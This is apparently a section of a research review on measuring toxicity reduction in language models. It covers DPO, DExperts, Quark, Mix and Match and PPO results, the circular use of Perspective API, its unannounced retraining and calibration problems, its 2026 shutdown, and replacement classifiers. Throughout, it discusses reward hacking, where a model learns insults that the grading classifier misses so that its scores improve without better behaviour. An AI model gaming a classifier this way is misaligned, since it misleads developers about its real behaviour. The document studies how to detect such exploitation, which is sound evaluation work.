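Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of a separate reward at each step. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments from the Civil Comments collection. They scored the responses with a classifier from the open-source Detoxify project, based on the language model RoBERTa. For each comment, they used the response with the lowest toxicity score as the better answer and the one with the highest score as the worse.

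For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(β [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the original model. An insult that the classifier misses can enter the training data as the better response.

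On 100 test comments, the share of responses that the same classifier scored at 0.5 or higher fell from 23% to 11%. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 percentage points. The experiment used one random seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy.

No one rated the responses by hand. Wehner and Fritz regard toxicity as easy to detect from a model's output, but it is difficult to detect in replies to toxic comments. *HateCheck* showed that Perspective API often flags sentences that quote or denounce hate speech. If Detoxify has the same fault, the model could have lowered its score partly by objecting less often to the comments it was answering.

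### Separating the training data from the grader

DExperts avoids using the same classifier for both training and scoring, although the separation is incomplete. Liu and colleagues trained its two guiding models on human-labelled comments from a public Jigsaw competition rather than on text selected by Perspective's scores. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among methods built on those scores, but that description fits the later version by Wang, Ping and colleagues better than the original.

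DExperts divides the harmless model's probability for each token by the toxic model's and raises the ratio to a power α. With α set to 2, a token that the harmless model considers twice as likely as the toxic model does becomes four times as likely, before the program rescales the probabilities. Liu and colleagues chose this value after considering the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, so Perspective API probably influenced the steering strength even though it did not label the training data.

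Perspective API also graded the output. Expected Maximum Toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.314 and Probability of Toxicity from 0.520 to 0.128. Because such classifiers are known to make errors, Liu and colleagues added a human test. They compared DExperts with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 prompts, using two pairs of continuations per prompt for each comparison. Three crowd workers rated each of the 960 pairs.

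Raters judged DExperts the less toxic 10 percent more often than GPT-2, and they also favoured it over the other three methods. Quark's margin was 14 points over GPT-2 and 4 over DExperts. The two sets of ratings are therefore largely consistent, though different people judged different texts. They disagree about DAPT. In the Quark study, DAPT did slightly better against Quark than DExperts did, but raters who compared DAPT and DExperts directly preferred DExperts. This makes it more likely that the tie between Quark and DAPT was partly due to chance.

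Faal and colleagues tried to improve the reward. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, trains a BERT classifier on the Jigsaw competition data to perform six tasks at once. The classifier learns to detect toxicity and its subtypes, and also to recognize references to gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. This is meant to keep it from treating the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

Training on all six tasks raised the classifier's F1 score for toxicity from 0.77 to 0.89 and its recall (sensitivity) from 0.71 to 0.90. The classifier became more accurate on that dataset, but it is unclear whether it also became less biased, because Faal and colleagues do not report how often it flags harmless comments about each group. They also did not train a language model with the single-task classifier as its reward, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra tasks from that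 of reinforcement learning.

Training the smallest GPT-2 with the new reward lowered its toxicity scores from Perspective API, measured over 20 continuations of each prompt. Expected Maximum Toxicity fell from 0.642 to 0.174 on toxic prompts and from 0.357 to 0.118 on non-toxic ones. Probability of Toxicity fell from 0.447 to 0.018 on prompts about African Americans, and fell similarly on prompts about other ethnic groups and both genders.

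The grader and the reward classifier were different models, but both belong to the Jigsaw family and may share errors about identity terms. A lower score on prompts about a group could mean that the model insults the group less or that it changes the subject sooner. Perplexity on prompts about religion rose from 71 to 95, a sign that the text had become less natural. The study has no human ratings, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

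### Whether a shared metric ranks methods fairly

The usual defence of grading with Perspective API is that it helps researchers compare methods. Liu and colleagues argue that automatic classifiers allow systematic comparison on a large scale. A test on 10,000 prompts yields 250,000 continuations per method, while their human study covered 960 pairs across all methods. The classifier could also rank the methods correctly even if it misstates every gain.

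That holds if the classifier's sensitivity s and false positive rate f are the same on every method's output. If s is also larger than f, a method with less toxic output always gets a better score.

The ranking can be wrong when methods exploit the classifier to different degrees. Suppose one method's model produces 5 percent toxic texts, and the classifier flags 80 percent of the toxic texts and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The measured toxicity rate is about 5 percent. A second method's model produces 6 percent toxic texts but has learned to write insults that the classifier misses, so the classifier flags only 30 percent of its toxic texts and 0.5 percent of its harmless ones. Its measured rate is 2.3 percent, so the second method ranks better although its output is more toxic.

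A drop in the classifier's sensitivity could explain a small difference more easily than a large one. By the earlier arithmetic, Perspective flags about 12 times as many of DAPT's continuations as Quark's. If false positives played no part, sensitivity would have to fall from 80 to about 6 percent on Quark's text for the two methods to be equally toxic. A smaller fall would be enough if many of DAPT's flagged texts were harmless. For Quark and PPO, a fall from 80 to about 63 percent would account for the whole difference. But these two methods optimize the same reward and may exploit it to a similar degree, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with DAPT.

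The human ratings of Quark partly support the shared metric. Excluding DAPT, the other five alternatives rank in the same order by Quark's margin over them in the human ratings on RealToxicityPrompts as they do by Perspective's Probability of Toxicity. There are too few ratings to determine the order of methods with similar scores, where differences in how much each method exploits the classifier would matter most.

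Published scores are also less comparable than they look. Lu and colleagues took all their comparison figures except PPO's from the DExperts paper, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* took figures from Lu and colleagues' paper, although Perspective API could change between studies. Reimplementing a method can affect scores even more. When Faal and colleagues tested DExperts on the smallest GPT-2, Probability of Toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.234 to 0.216. DAPT did better than DExperts in that test, whereas Liu and colleagues had found the opposite with a larger model.

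Some recent work uses different classifiers for the reward and the grading. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) follows an example published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in which one hate-speech classifier provides the reward and another measures toxicity. The paper plots both scores during training to show whether they diverge. *RL-IF* (2026) uses the same pair of classifiers explicitly to guard against reward hacking, meaning a better reward without better behaviour. However, the grading classifier comes from DaNLP, a toolkit for Danish, so it may be unreliable on English text even though it played no part in training the English-language models.

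## Checking a detoxified model with a second classifier

The easiest check on a detoxified model is to score its texts again with a held-out classifier. In studies that do this, the second classifier usually ranks the methods in roughly the same order as the training classifier, but the gains differ in size. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a smaller gain under the second classifier does not by itself mean that the model exploited the training classifier's errors.

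### Internal and external accuracy

Papers on steering language models with classifiers often report two accuracy figures for each method. "Internal" accuracy is the share of texts in which the guiding classifier detects the intended attribute, and "external" accuracy is the share in which a held-out classifier detects it. In *Mix and Match*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) explain that high internal accuracy is to be expected, since their method samples texts according to the internal classifier's scores. They could have guided the text with existing public classifiers, but set these aside to compare their method fairly with others.

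Their method starts from a prompt followed by blanks. BERT proposes a word for one position at a time, and the program accepts or rejects each change at random, favouring changes that lower the total

E(x) = F(x) − α log p(a | x)

Here F(x) is lower for text that BERT scores as more natural, p(a | x) is the internal classifier's probability that text x has the wanted attribute a, and α sets the classifier's influence. The program goes over the whole text 8 to 15 times, so the classifier can affect every word.

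In one test, Mireshghallah and colleagues generated 20 texts for each of 14 prompts and two target sentiments, and compared their method with PPLM. The internal and external classifiers were both BERT models trained on Yelp reviews. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

| Length in tokens | Mix and Match, internal | Mix and Match, external | PPLM, internal | PPLM, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
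| 12 | 94.3 | 65.1 | 71.7 | 58.0 |
| 20 | 96.3 | 65.9 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| 50 | 93.8 | 68.6 | 73.6 | 60.7 |

Mix and Match's lead over PPLM shrinks from more than 20 points on its internal classifier to about 8 on the external one. PPLM's results suggest an explanation other than Mix and Match exploiting its own classifier. PPLM's accuracy also dropped on the external classifier, even though PPLM used its own discriminator rather than Mix and Match's internal classifier.

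Half the texts had a positive target and half a negative one, so a method that ignored the target would score 50 percent on any classifier. Measured from that baseline, the gain on the external classifier was 34 to 42 percent of the gain on the internal one for Mix and Match, and 31 to 45 percent for PPLM. The external classifier seems to have responded less to this kind of text whichever method produced it, which would explain most of the drop from internal to external gains. PPLM's external gains are only 8 to 11 points, with a standard error of about 2, so this comparison can't rule out a moderate amount of exploitation.

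A second task, rewriting 1,000 review sentences to reverse their sentiment, shows more signs of exploitation. Two earlier systems that had not used the internal classifier scored about 5 points lower on the external classifier than on the internal one. Mix and Match dropped 7.5 points, from 97.5 to 90.0, when it gave more weight to the classifier, and 11.9 points, from 94.7 to 82.9, when it gave more weight to staying close to the original. The second version changed fewer words (1.8 per sentence instead of 2.8), and an edit that barely passes one classifier may fail another. Human rewrites scored only 83.7 internally and 85.6 externally, and an internal score far above that of good human rewrites is a warning sign even without a second classifier.

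External classifiers can also fail badly. In a task that involved rewriting informal sentences as formal ones, the external classifier labeled only 9.4 percent of the data set's own formal reference sentences as formal, compared with 23.1 percent of Mix and Match's rewrites. A held-out classifier should be tested on texts with known labels before its scores are used as a check.

### Three classifiers for sentiment

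Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, compared four methods that search for text with a high value of

λ₁ log P(x) + λ₂ f(x)

where P is the language model's probability for text x, f is the internal classifier's score, and the two weights balance fluency against control. COLD and MuCoLa, both from 2022, make small changes to a numerical representation of the text. BOLT, from 2023, tunes numbers that it adds to the model's next-token scores. Pynadath and Zhang's own method, DAB, uses the internal classifier to choose replacement words and then has the language model rewrite the text with a preference for similar words. After repeating this 20 times, it keeps the version with the best internal score, so it uses the classifier for both steering and selection.

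They also tested LM-Steer, which adjusts the language model's word representations using labelled sentences and has no internal classifier. The table gives the average probability of positive sentiment according to each of three classifiers, all versions of RoBERTa. SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Method | Internal, trained on Yelp | External, trained on Yelp | External, trained on SST-2 |
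|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 |
| MuCoLa | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 |
| DAB | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 |
| LM-Steer | – | 0.900 | 0.948 |

COLD, BOLT and DAB score lower on both external classifiers than on the internal one, but MuCoLa does not. This reverses the order of BOLT and MuCoLa. BOLT leads by 0.062 on the internal classifier but trails by 0.096 and 0.021 on the external ones.

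Scores drop more on the external classifier trained on the same Yelp reviews as the internal one. If only shared training data mattered, that classifier should have agreed more closely with the internal one. But the SST-2 classifier scored every method higher than the external Yelp classifier did, so it may be more lenient. The comparison includes no unsteered text, which would have shown how much of each score comes from leniency and how much from steering.

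LM-Steer was trained on SST-2, so the Yelp classifier is the more independent check on it. Using two data sets means that at least one classifier scoring each method was trained on different data from that method, which Pynadath and Zhang give as a reason to consider the comparison fair.

Agreement between sentiment classifiers is weak evidence that the text is well written. One of LM-Steer's samples describes a horseman who delivers something "stunningly beautiful, wonderfully lyrical, beautifully tender", and continues in the same way. Both external classifiers gave the method high scores, but a separate model that estimates whether text is grammatical gave it the lowest score of the five methods.

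### The same methods on toxicity

For detoxification, Pynadath and Zhang generated 20-token continuations of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The internal classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, and it was 94 percent accurate on comments held back from training. The external classifier was Perspective API.

| Method | Internal toxicity score | Perspective, average maximum | Perspective, share toxic |
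|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.136 | 0.266 | 10.2% |
| MuCoLa | 0.098 | 0.269 | 7.6% |
| BOLT | 0.065 | 0.264 | 6.8% |
| DAB | 0.057 | 0.211 | 6.8% |

The internal score and Perspective's average maximum are different quantities, so only their rankings are comparable, and the gap between them is not evidence for or against exploitation. DAB ranks first on both. The other three methods differ widely on the internal score (COLD's is twice BOLT's) but are practically tied on Perspective's average maximum, with standard errors of 0.006 or 0.007. Ranking the methods by the share of texts that Perspective classifies as toxic gives the same order as the internal score, except that BOLT and DAB tie.

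Perspective's scores therefore support ranking DAB first, but they don't establish the order of the other methods. This evidence would be stronger if the internal classifier had not been trained on Jigsaw's data. As in the sentiment test, the table has no result for unsteered text, so it cannot show how much toxicity any method removed.

### Four classifiers after reinforcement learning

*Dr. Post-Training* gives stronger evidence that a result can hold up under a different classifier. The experiment used PPO to detoxify the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, with rewards from a hate-speech classifier published by Facebook. Training used about 28,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and five random seeds for each method. Each trained model then continued 500 new prompts with toxicity scores above 0.5, and four classifiers scored the continuations: the reward classifier, a classifier from DaNLP, and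 two English classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data.

The experiment compared standard PPO, which learns from every text the model writes, with methods that discard some of them. These methods discard a text if training on it would move the model's weights away from a target direction. In the successful versions, the target is the direction that raises the average reward, so they rely on the reward classifier even more than standard PPO does. If their advantage came mainly from that classifier's errors, it should not have appeared in the other three classifiers' scores.

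They confirmed it. The table shows the average toxicity probability in percent, with standard errors in brackets, for the versions that estimated the target direction from separate prompts.

| Method | DaNLP classifier | Reward classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 6.98 (0.45) | 0.20 (0.06) |
| Selection once per round | 1.71 (0.28) | 0.01 (0.00) |
| Selection in every small batch | 0.84 (0.37) | 0.01 (0.00) |
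| Selection in every small batch, separately for each layer | 0.68 (0.15) | 0.02 (0.01) |

Compared with standard PPO, the selection methods scored 76 to 90 percent lower on the DaNLP classifier and 90 to 95 percent lower on the reward classifier. They also scored about ten times lower on both Jigsaw-trained classifiers. The advantage held when the experiment used an approximation that took less compute to choose the texts.

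The classifiers do not agree, however, on the order of the three selection methods. The DaNLP classifier ranks selection once per round clearly last, while the others show no clear difference among the three. The methods' scores are so close to zero that they depend on very few texts. One text scoring near 1 among 500 raises the average by 0.20 percentage points, which is standard PPO's entire score on the reward classifier.

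Versions whose target was PPO's own training loss did little better than standard PPO. One of them scored 0.06 percent on the reward classifier, 70 percent lower than standard PPO, but 7.99 percent on the DaNLP classifier, slightly higher than standard PPO. Exploiting the reward classifier would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since the DaNLP score has a standard error of 2.26.

The classifiers differ much more in how toxic they rate the models after training. For standard PPO, the DaNLP classifier's average score is 35 times the reward classifier's. The paper plots the original model's scores but doesn't list the numbers. It bases its argument on differences between training methods, not on how much toxicity PPO removed.

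The DaNLP classifier may be unreliable on English text. According to Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, it detects whether a Danish text is offensive and builds on a Danish language model. It was trained on social media data, which DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection* identifies as Facebook comments. *Dr. Post-Training* follows earlier work in using this classifier as the main judge, so the two English classifiers in the appendix matter more to the argument than their placement suggests.

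The Hugging Face example on which the experiment builds also used the reward classifier to choose which models to detoxify. The stated reason was simplicity. Its smallest model was the one that had appeared most toxic. Choosing models this way favours those whose harmless text the classifier rates as too toxic, and training can then lower the score by removing those false positives.

### The same order, but gains of different sizes

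*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* reports scores from two classifiers, Perspective API and an open classifier based on RoBERTa, at many strengths of detoxification. Neither classifier guided the text it scored. The paper's methods add β times a predicted reward to the score of each likely next token, so a larger β means stronger steering. The reward models learned from 2 million comments labelled for Jigsaw, and GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts.

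The results below are for an existing reward model that the paper used as a baseline, with each token chosen from the 20 most likely.

| β | Expected Maximum Toxicity, Perspective | Expected Maximum Toxicity, open classifier | Probability of Toxicity, Perspective | Probability of Toxicity, open classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.077 | 0.223 |
| 50 | 0.184 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 0.097 |
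| 100 | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

Measured toxicity falls on both classifiers with every increase in β, but which classifier shows the larger fall depends on the metric. Between β = 10 and β = 100, Expected Maximum Toxicity falls by 44 percent on Perspective and 70 percent on the open classifier. Probability of Toxicity falls by about 94 percent on Perspective and 77 percent on the open classifier.

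At β = 10, the open classifier labels about three times as many prompts toxic as Perspective does, and at β = 100 about ten times as many. The growing ratio could mean that steering favors toxic text that both Perspective and the Jigsaw-trained reward model mistake for non-toxic. It could also come from the 0.5 threshold, if Perspective scores most of the remaining toxic texts just below it. The two classifiers' scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

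Two classifiers that agree on a large difference between methods can still rank similar methods differently. At β = 200, a reward model trained directly on the labels scored slightly better on Perspective than one trained to imitate the baseline, with Expected Maximum Toxicity of 0.113 against 0.117. On the open classifier, the directly trained model scored clearly worse, 0.056 against 0.038.

Changing the classifier is less likely to change the ranking of detoxification methods than the measured size of their gains. A classifier can preserve the ranking if its error rates are similar on every method's output, but a developer has to know those rates to find the true size of a gain, which requires human labels.

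### Testing for shared errors

Jigsaw's labels were used to train Pynadath and Zhang's internal classifier, the reward models in the low-rank study and two of the four classifiers in *Dr. Post-Training*. Perspective API is also a Jigsaw product. Where those labels are wrong, the classifiers may agree only because they share the same errors.

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra classifiers. Suppose the scores of k classifiers have errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Their average is then as precise as the average of

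k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

classifiers with independent errors. If ρ is 0.6, four classifiers are worth only 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7.

Using a classifier trained on different data should lower ρ but may not bring it to zero, because sarcasm and insults that depend on context are hard for most classifiers, whatever comments they were trained on. They could be hard for a language-model judge too. Developers therefore need to measure ρ instead of inferring it from a list of training sets.

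The direct way to measure how often two classifiers make the same errors is to have people label a sample of texts, including texts with low scores, and count the errors the classifiers share. The sample must come from the detoxified model rather than the original. Suppose people find 200 toxic texts, and each classifier misses 60 of them. If the errors were independent, both classifiers would miss the same text in about 18 cases (30 percent of 60). If they both miss 45, the second classifier fails on three quarters of the toxic texts that the first missed, so a low score from the second adds little evidence that a text is harmless. The harmless texts need a separate count, since two classifiers can share false positives without sharing false negatives.

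A developer can also train one model against each classifier and score both models with both classifiers. Mireshghallah and colleagues did something close to this in a task unrelated to toxicity, rewriting sentences so that characters act more decisively (for example, changing "needed new shoes" to "got new shoes"). They measured success with a trained classifier and a list of decisive verbs.

| Version optimized for | Success by the classifier | Success by the word list |
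|---|---|---|
| Neither (original sentences) | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| The classifier | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| The word list | 23.1% | 86.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 89.4% |

Each single-measure version scores best on the measure it was optimized for, and the gains carry over unevenly to the other measure. Optimizing for the classifier raised the word-list score by 59 points, but optimizing for the word list raised the classifier's score by only 16. How closely the two measures seem to agree therefore depends on which one is optimized and which is used as the check.

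The version optimized for both measures scores about 90 percent on each, but neither measure is held out any longer, so checking that result would require a third measure. A developer detoxifying a model likewise loses the second classifier as a held-out measure by adding it to the reward, or by repeatedly adjusting the method until that classifier's score improves.

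## Perspective API as source of labels, filter and grader

Perspective API was free, returned scores within about a tenth of a second and accepted unprocessed text. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Researchers used it to label training data, filter corpora and grade language models, sometimes all in the same study. Its errors, and any changes Jigsaw made to it, could therefore affect results across a whole field.

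### What researchers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three publication databases, followed up some citations, and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. They assigned each paper to one category.

| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
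| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of the tool itself | 18 |

Filtering and grading were both common in the surveyed papers, but the survey gives each paper only one category, so it doesn't count the papers that used the classifier in two roles. Hartmann and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues for filtering and Gehman and colleagues for evaluation, but both teams filtered training text with Perspective API and then graded the resulting models with it.

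The 83 baseline papers are also weaker evidence of the classifier's quality than one might expect from so many papers. Labels in toxicity test sets usually come from the same rating instructions as Perspective's training data, so a good result shows that the classifier follows those instructions but doesn't show whether they capture toxicity well.

Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that the team was thinking about people talking to each other when it built Perspective API.

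### Testing the circularity argument

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field used Perspective API in a circular way. Researchers first used its scores as training labels for other classifiers and for detoxification methods. They then tested the resulting models against Perspective's scores, or against benchmarks it had labelled. Finally, they used Perspective API to grade language models built from its own labels, so any errors those models had inherited went unnoticed.

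*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) used Perspective API to classify its documents and cited an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on test sets. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one.) Gehman and colleagues trained three of their detoxification methods on documents labelled by Perspective API.

Hartmann and colleagues also cite DExperts for both the first and the third step, but its guiding models learned from human labels. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a competing method, DAPT, learned from Perspective's scores, but DExperts did much better. Sharing labels with the grader may have helped DAPT, but not enough to make up for being a weaker method.

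Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search, and they do not measure how much the circularity inflated any result. Their point that a toxicity score cannot show which harmless texts a filter has removed needs no such measurement, because the classifier scores only what the model writes.

They also report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each input, an undocumented limit. A filter that submitted whole web pages would therefore have scored only their opening lines. Short continuations would have fit within the limit, so the same classifier could have checked text less thoroughly as a filter than as a grader.

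### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time to correct its weaknesses. It did not let users choose an earlier version, and it warned them that scores could change without an announcement. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the consequences by rescoring old texts.

Gehman and colleagues scored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective API before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023, about 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way. They report a 49 percent fall in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46 percent. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the score range fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

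Some of the changes were clear improvements. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several unusual compounds of swearwords that the old version had missed now scored high. These examples come from the ten largest changes in each direction, so they are not typical, but they show that even a better classifier can make results harder to compare.

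The second test used HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM kept the toxicity scores each model received when it was added. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models. On toxic prompts, the share of continuations classified as toxic changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, while its text-davinci-002 fell three places even though its score stayed at 0.101. The least toxic models hardly moved.

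HELM reports results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, so the prompts matter as well as the continuations. These are the shares of toxic continuations for text-curie-001, calculated from the same texts each time.

| What was rescored | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (published result) | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Continuations only | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Continuations and prompts | 12.8% | 2.1% |

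Rescoring the prompts raises both figures. The prompts that lose their toxic label are probably milder than those that keep it but harsher than the typical non-toxic prompt, so moving them to the non-toxic group raises the average for each group. Researchers often kept the prompt labels from 2020 and scored only the new continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues consider this practice incorrect, and it made models look less toxic than a consistent measurement would have.

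### Gains that appear or disappear with an update

Suppose that 5 percent of a model's texts are toxic, and that the classifier flags 80 percent of toxic texts and 5 percent of harmless ones. The measured toxicity is 0.8 × 5 + 0.05 × 95, or about 8.8 percent. Jigsaw then retrains the classifier so that it flags only 1 percent of harmless texts. The same model's measured toxicity drops to about 5 percent. Comparing a new method's score with the old published figure would then show a fall of over 40 percent, even if the method has no effect.

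An update to the classifier can also hide a real gain. Suppose a new method lowers true toxicity from 6 to 4 percent, while an update raises the classifier's sensitivity from 60 to 90 percent and leaves its false positive rate at 1 percent. Measured toxicity would be 4.5 percent for the old model, scored before the update, and 4.6 percent for the new model, scored after it.

Pozzobon and colleagues found a change of this size in the scores for UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts a model's predictions as it generates text. Its published Expected Maximum Toxicity was 33.2 percent. Rescoring the same texts in 2023, only months after a conference accepted the paper, gave 23.6 percent. A later method as toxic as UDDIA would have appeared 29 percent less toxic if its 2023 score were compared with the published figure.

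The UDDIA paper took its comparison scores from the 2021 DExperts paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts behind those scores too, and placed each method on a scale between the best and the worst. In the published scores for Expected Maximum Toxicity, UDDIA achieved about 92 percent of DExperts' improvement over GPT-2, but after rescoring it achieved about 80 percent. Mixing scores from different dates had made UDDIA look somewhat better than it was.

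DAPT moved the other way, from about 46 to about 61 percent of DExperts' improvement. This is a small test of the circularity argument, because the 2023 version of Perspective API was not used to choose DAPT's training documents. If DAPT had mainly learned to produce toxic text that the old version missed, the new version should have rated it worse relative to the others. Instead, the old version seems to have underestimated DAPT's improvement, perhaps because more of DAPT's flagged texts were false positives. That would fit the human raters' finding that DAPT's output was as mild as Quark's. But this is a single method, and two versions of a Jigsaw classifier may well miss the same kinds of abuse.

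To avoid such mix-ups, Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' output with the date it was scored, and to rescore old output before comparing it with new. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts whenever a model is added, and rescoring every model if the control scores change.

### Whether the scores are probabilities

Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities, but Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, matches the first description, saying that a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

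Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective API's scores with human labels on tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 tweets evenly from across the range of scores, and five trained annotators labelled each one using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Tweets that Perspective API scored at about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic by majority vote. Individual annotators labelled between 12 and 103 tweets as toxic, but the scores were too high compared with any one annotator's labels.

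The classifier still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.90, but its scores were poor estimates of the probability that a tweet was toxic. Vidgen and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for toxic, 0 for not). On held-out tweets, the Brier score was 0.25, no better than predicting 0.5 for every tweet. It fell to 0.06 after they adjusted the classifier's scores using the other labelled tweets.

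Both descriptions are therefore partly right. Jigsaw did calibrate the scores, but on a far more toxic collection than these tweets. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw did this mainly so that 0.8 would remain a useful cut-off for moderators when it updated the model.

Calibration matters when researchers treat the scores as probabilities, for instance by adding them up to estimate how many texts are toxic, or by assuming that a text scoring above 0.5 is more likely toxic than not. The Probability of Toxicity metric uses that threshold. If the calibration curve for the election tweets also held for model output, most continuations scoring just above 0.5 would be harmless. The metric would then overstate how toxic a model was before detoxification, and could also overstate the gain in percentage points.

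Recalibrating the scores once would not solve this for detoxified models. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, point out that different kinds of text can receive the same score, so the share of texts at that score that are toxic changes when the mix changes. Suppose that 100 of a model's continuations score about 0.8, and that 80 are insults and 20 are harmless mentions of a minority group. The score is then calibrated. If detoxification removes 75 of the insults and 5 of the harmless mentions, the remaining 20 texts still score about 0.8, but only 5 of them, or 25 percent, are toxic. Welbl and colleagues' raters found the same pattern among the highest-scoring texts. A researcher would therefore need new human labels for each detoxified model.

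### What the closure puts out of reach

Jigsaw will switch Perspective API off on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives three reasons: AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and Jigsaw's mission has moved on to new challenges. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026, and it offers no direct help with switching to another tool.

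Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of 5,897,618 scores, collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026, for texts from 77 datasets. It covers RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and HateCheck, as well as some texts from studies of detoxification methods. It contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to obtain from the original datasets. Because Jigsaw publishes no version numbers, each score carries only the date and time of the request.

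The archive preserves scores from 2026, not from the versions used to grade most of the published work, which were already unavailable. Its list of datasets also omits the stored outputs of HELM and DExperts. People or other classifiers can still rate such texts where researchers have released them. After the closure, nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for an unscored text, so new methods cannot be compared with old ones on the same scale. If a study published its scores but not its texts, nobody can check the reported gain.

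### Replacements and their independence

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Its weights are public, so researchers can keep a copy and repeat a measurement years later. But it was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, as were DExperts, PPLM's toxicity discriminator and Reinforce-Detoxify's reward classifier, so for those models it would be a held-out classifier but not an independent one. Wehner and Fritz, as well as Shao and colleagues, have already used Detoxify both to choose training text and to grade the result, which repeats the circular pattern.

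OpenAI's moderation service is also free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the classifier behind it, much as Jigsaw did with Perspective. OpenAI also develops language models that the classifier would be used to grade, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company trained those models with it.

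Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models with public weights that judge a text against a written policy. Researchers can therefore state exactly what they count as toxic, but two studies that use the same model with different policies are not measuring the same thing. Researchers need to record the policy as well as the weights for a result to be repeatable. Both companies also build other language models, so the conflict of interest remains.

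Hartmann and colleagues conclude that none of these tools is adequate. They want a successor that is open source, independent of any company, and never used both to label training data and to grade the models trained on it. The first two conditions do not guarantee the third and may make it harder to meet, because any developer can train a model against a classifier whose weights are public. An institution could avoid this by keeping its current grading classifier private and publishing each version when it is retired, though this would delay outside audits. Until a successor exists, they recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated open-weight classifier reported alongside them.

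## Human ratings as the reference

Human labels are the natural reference because toxicity is defined in terms of people's reactions. To measure a human-rated gain, a developer gives the original and detoxified models the same prompts, randomly samples continuations from both, shuffles them, and has people label them without knowing which model wrote each one. But a sample that is too small, or that leaves out the texts a classifier gets wrong, can mislead as badly as the classifier.

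### Labels and pairwise choices

Raters can label each text as toxic or not, or they can compare two texts and choose the less toxic one. Only labels give a toxicity rate that a developer can compare with the classifier's, because choosing the less toxic text doesn't establish whether either text is toxic.

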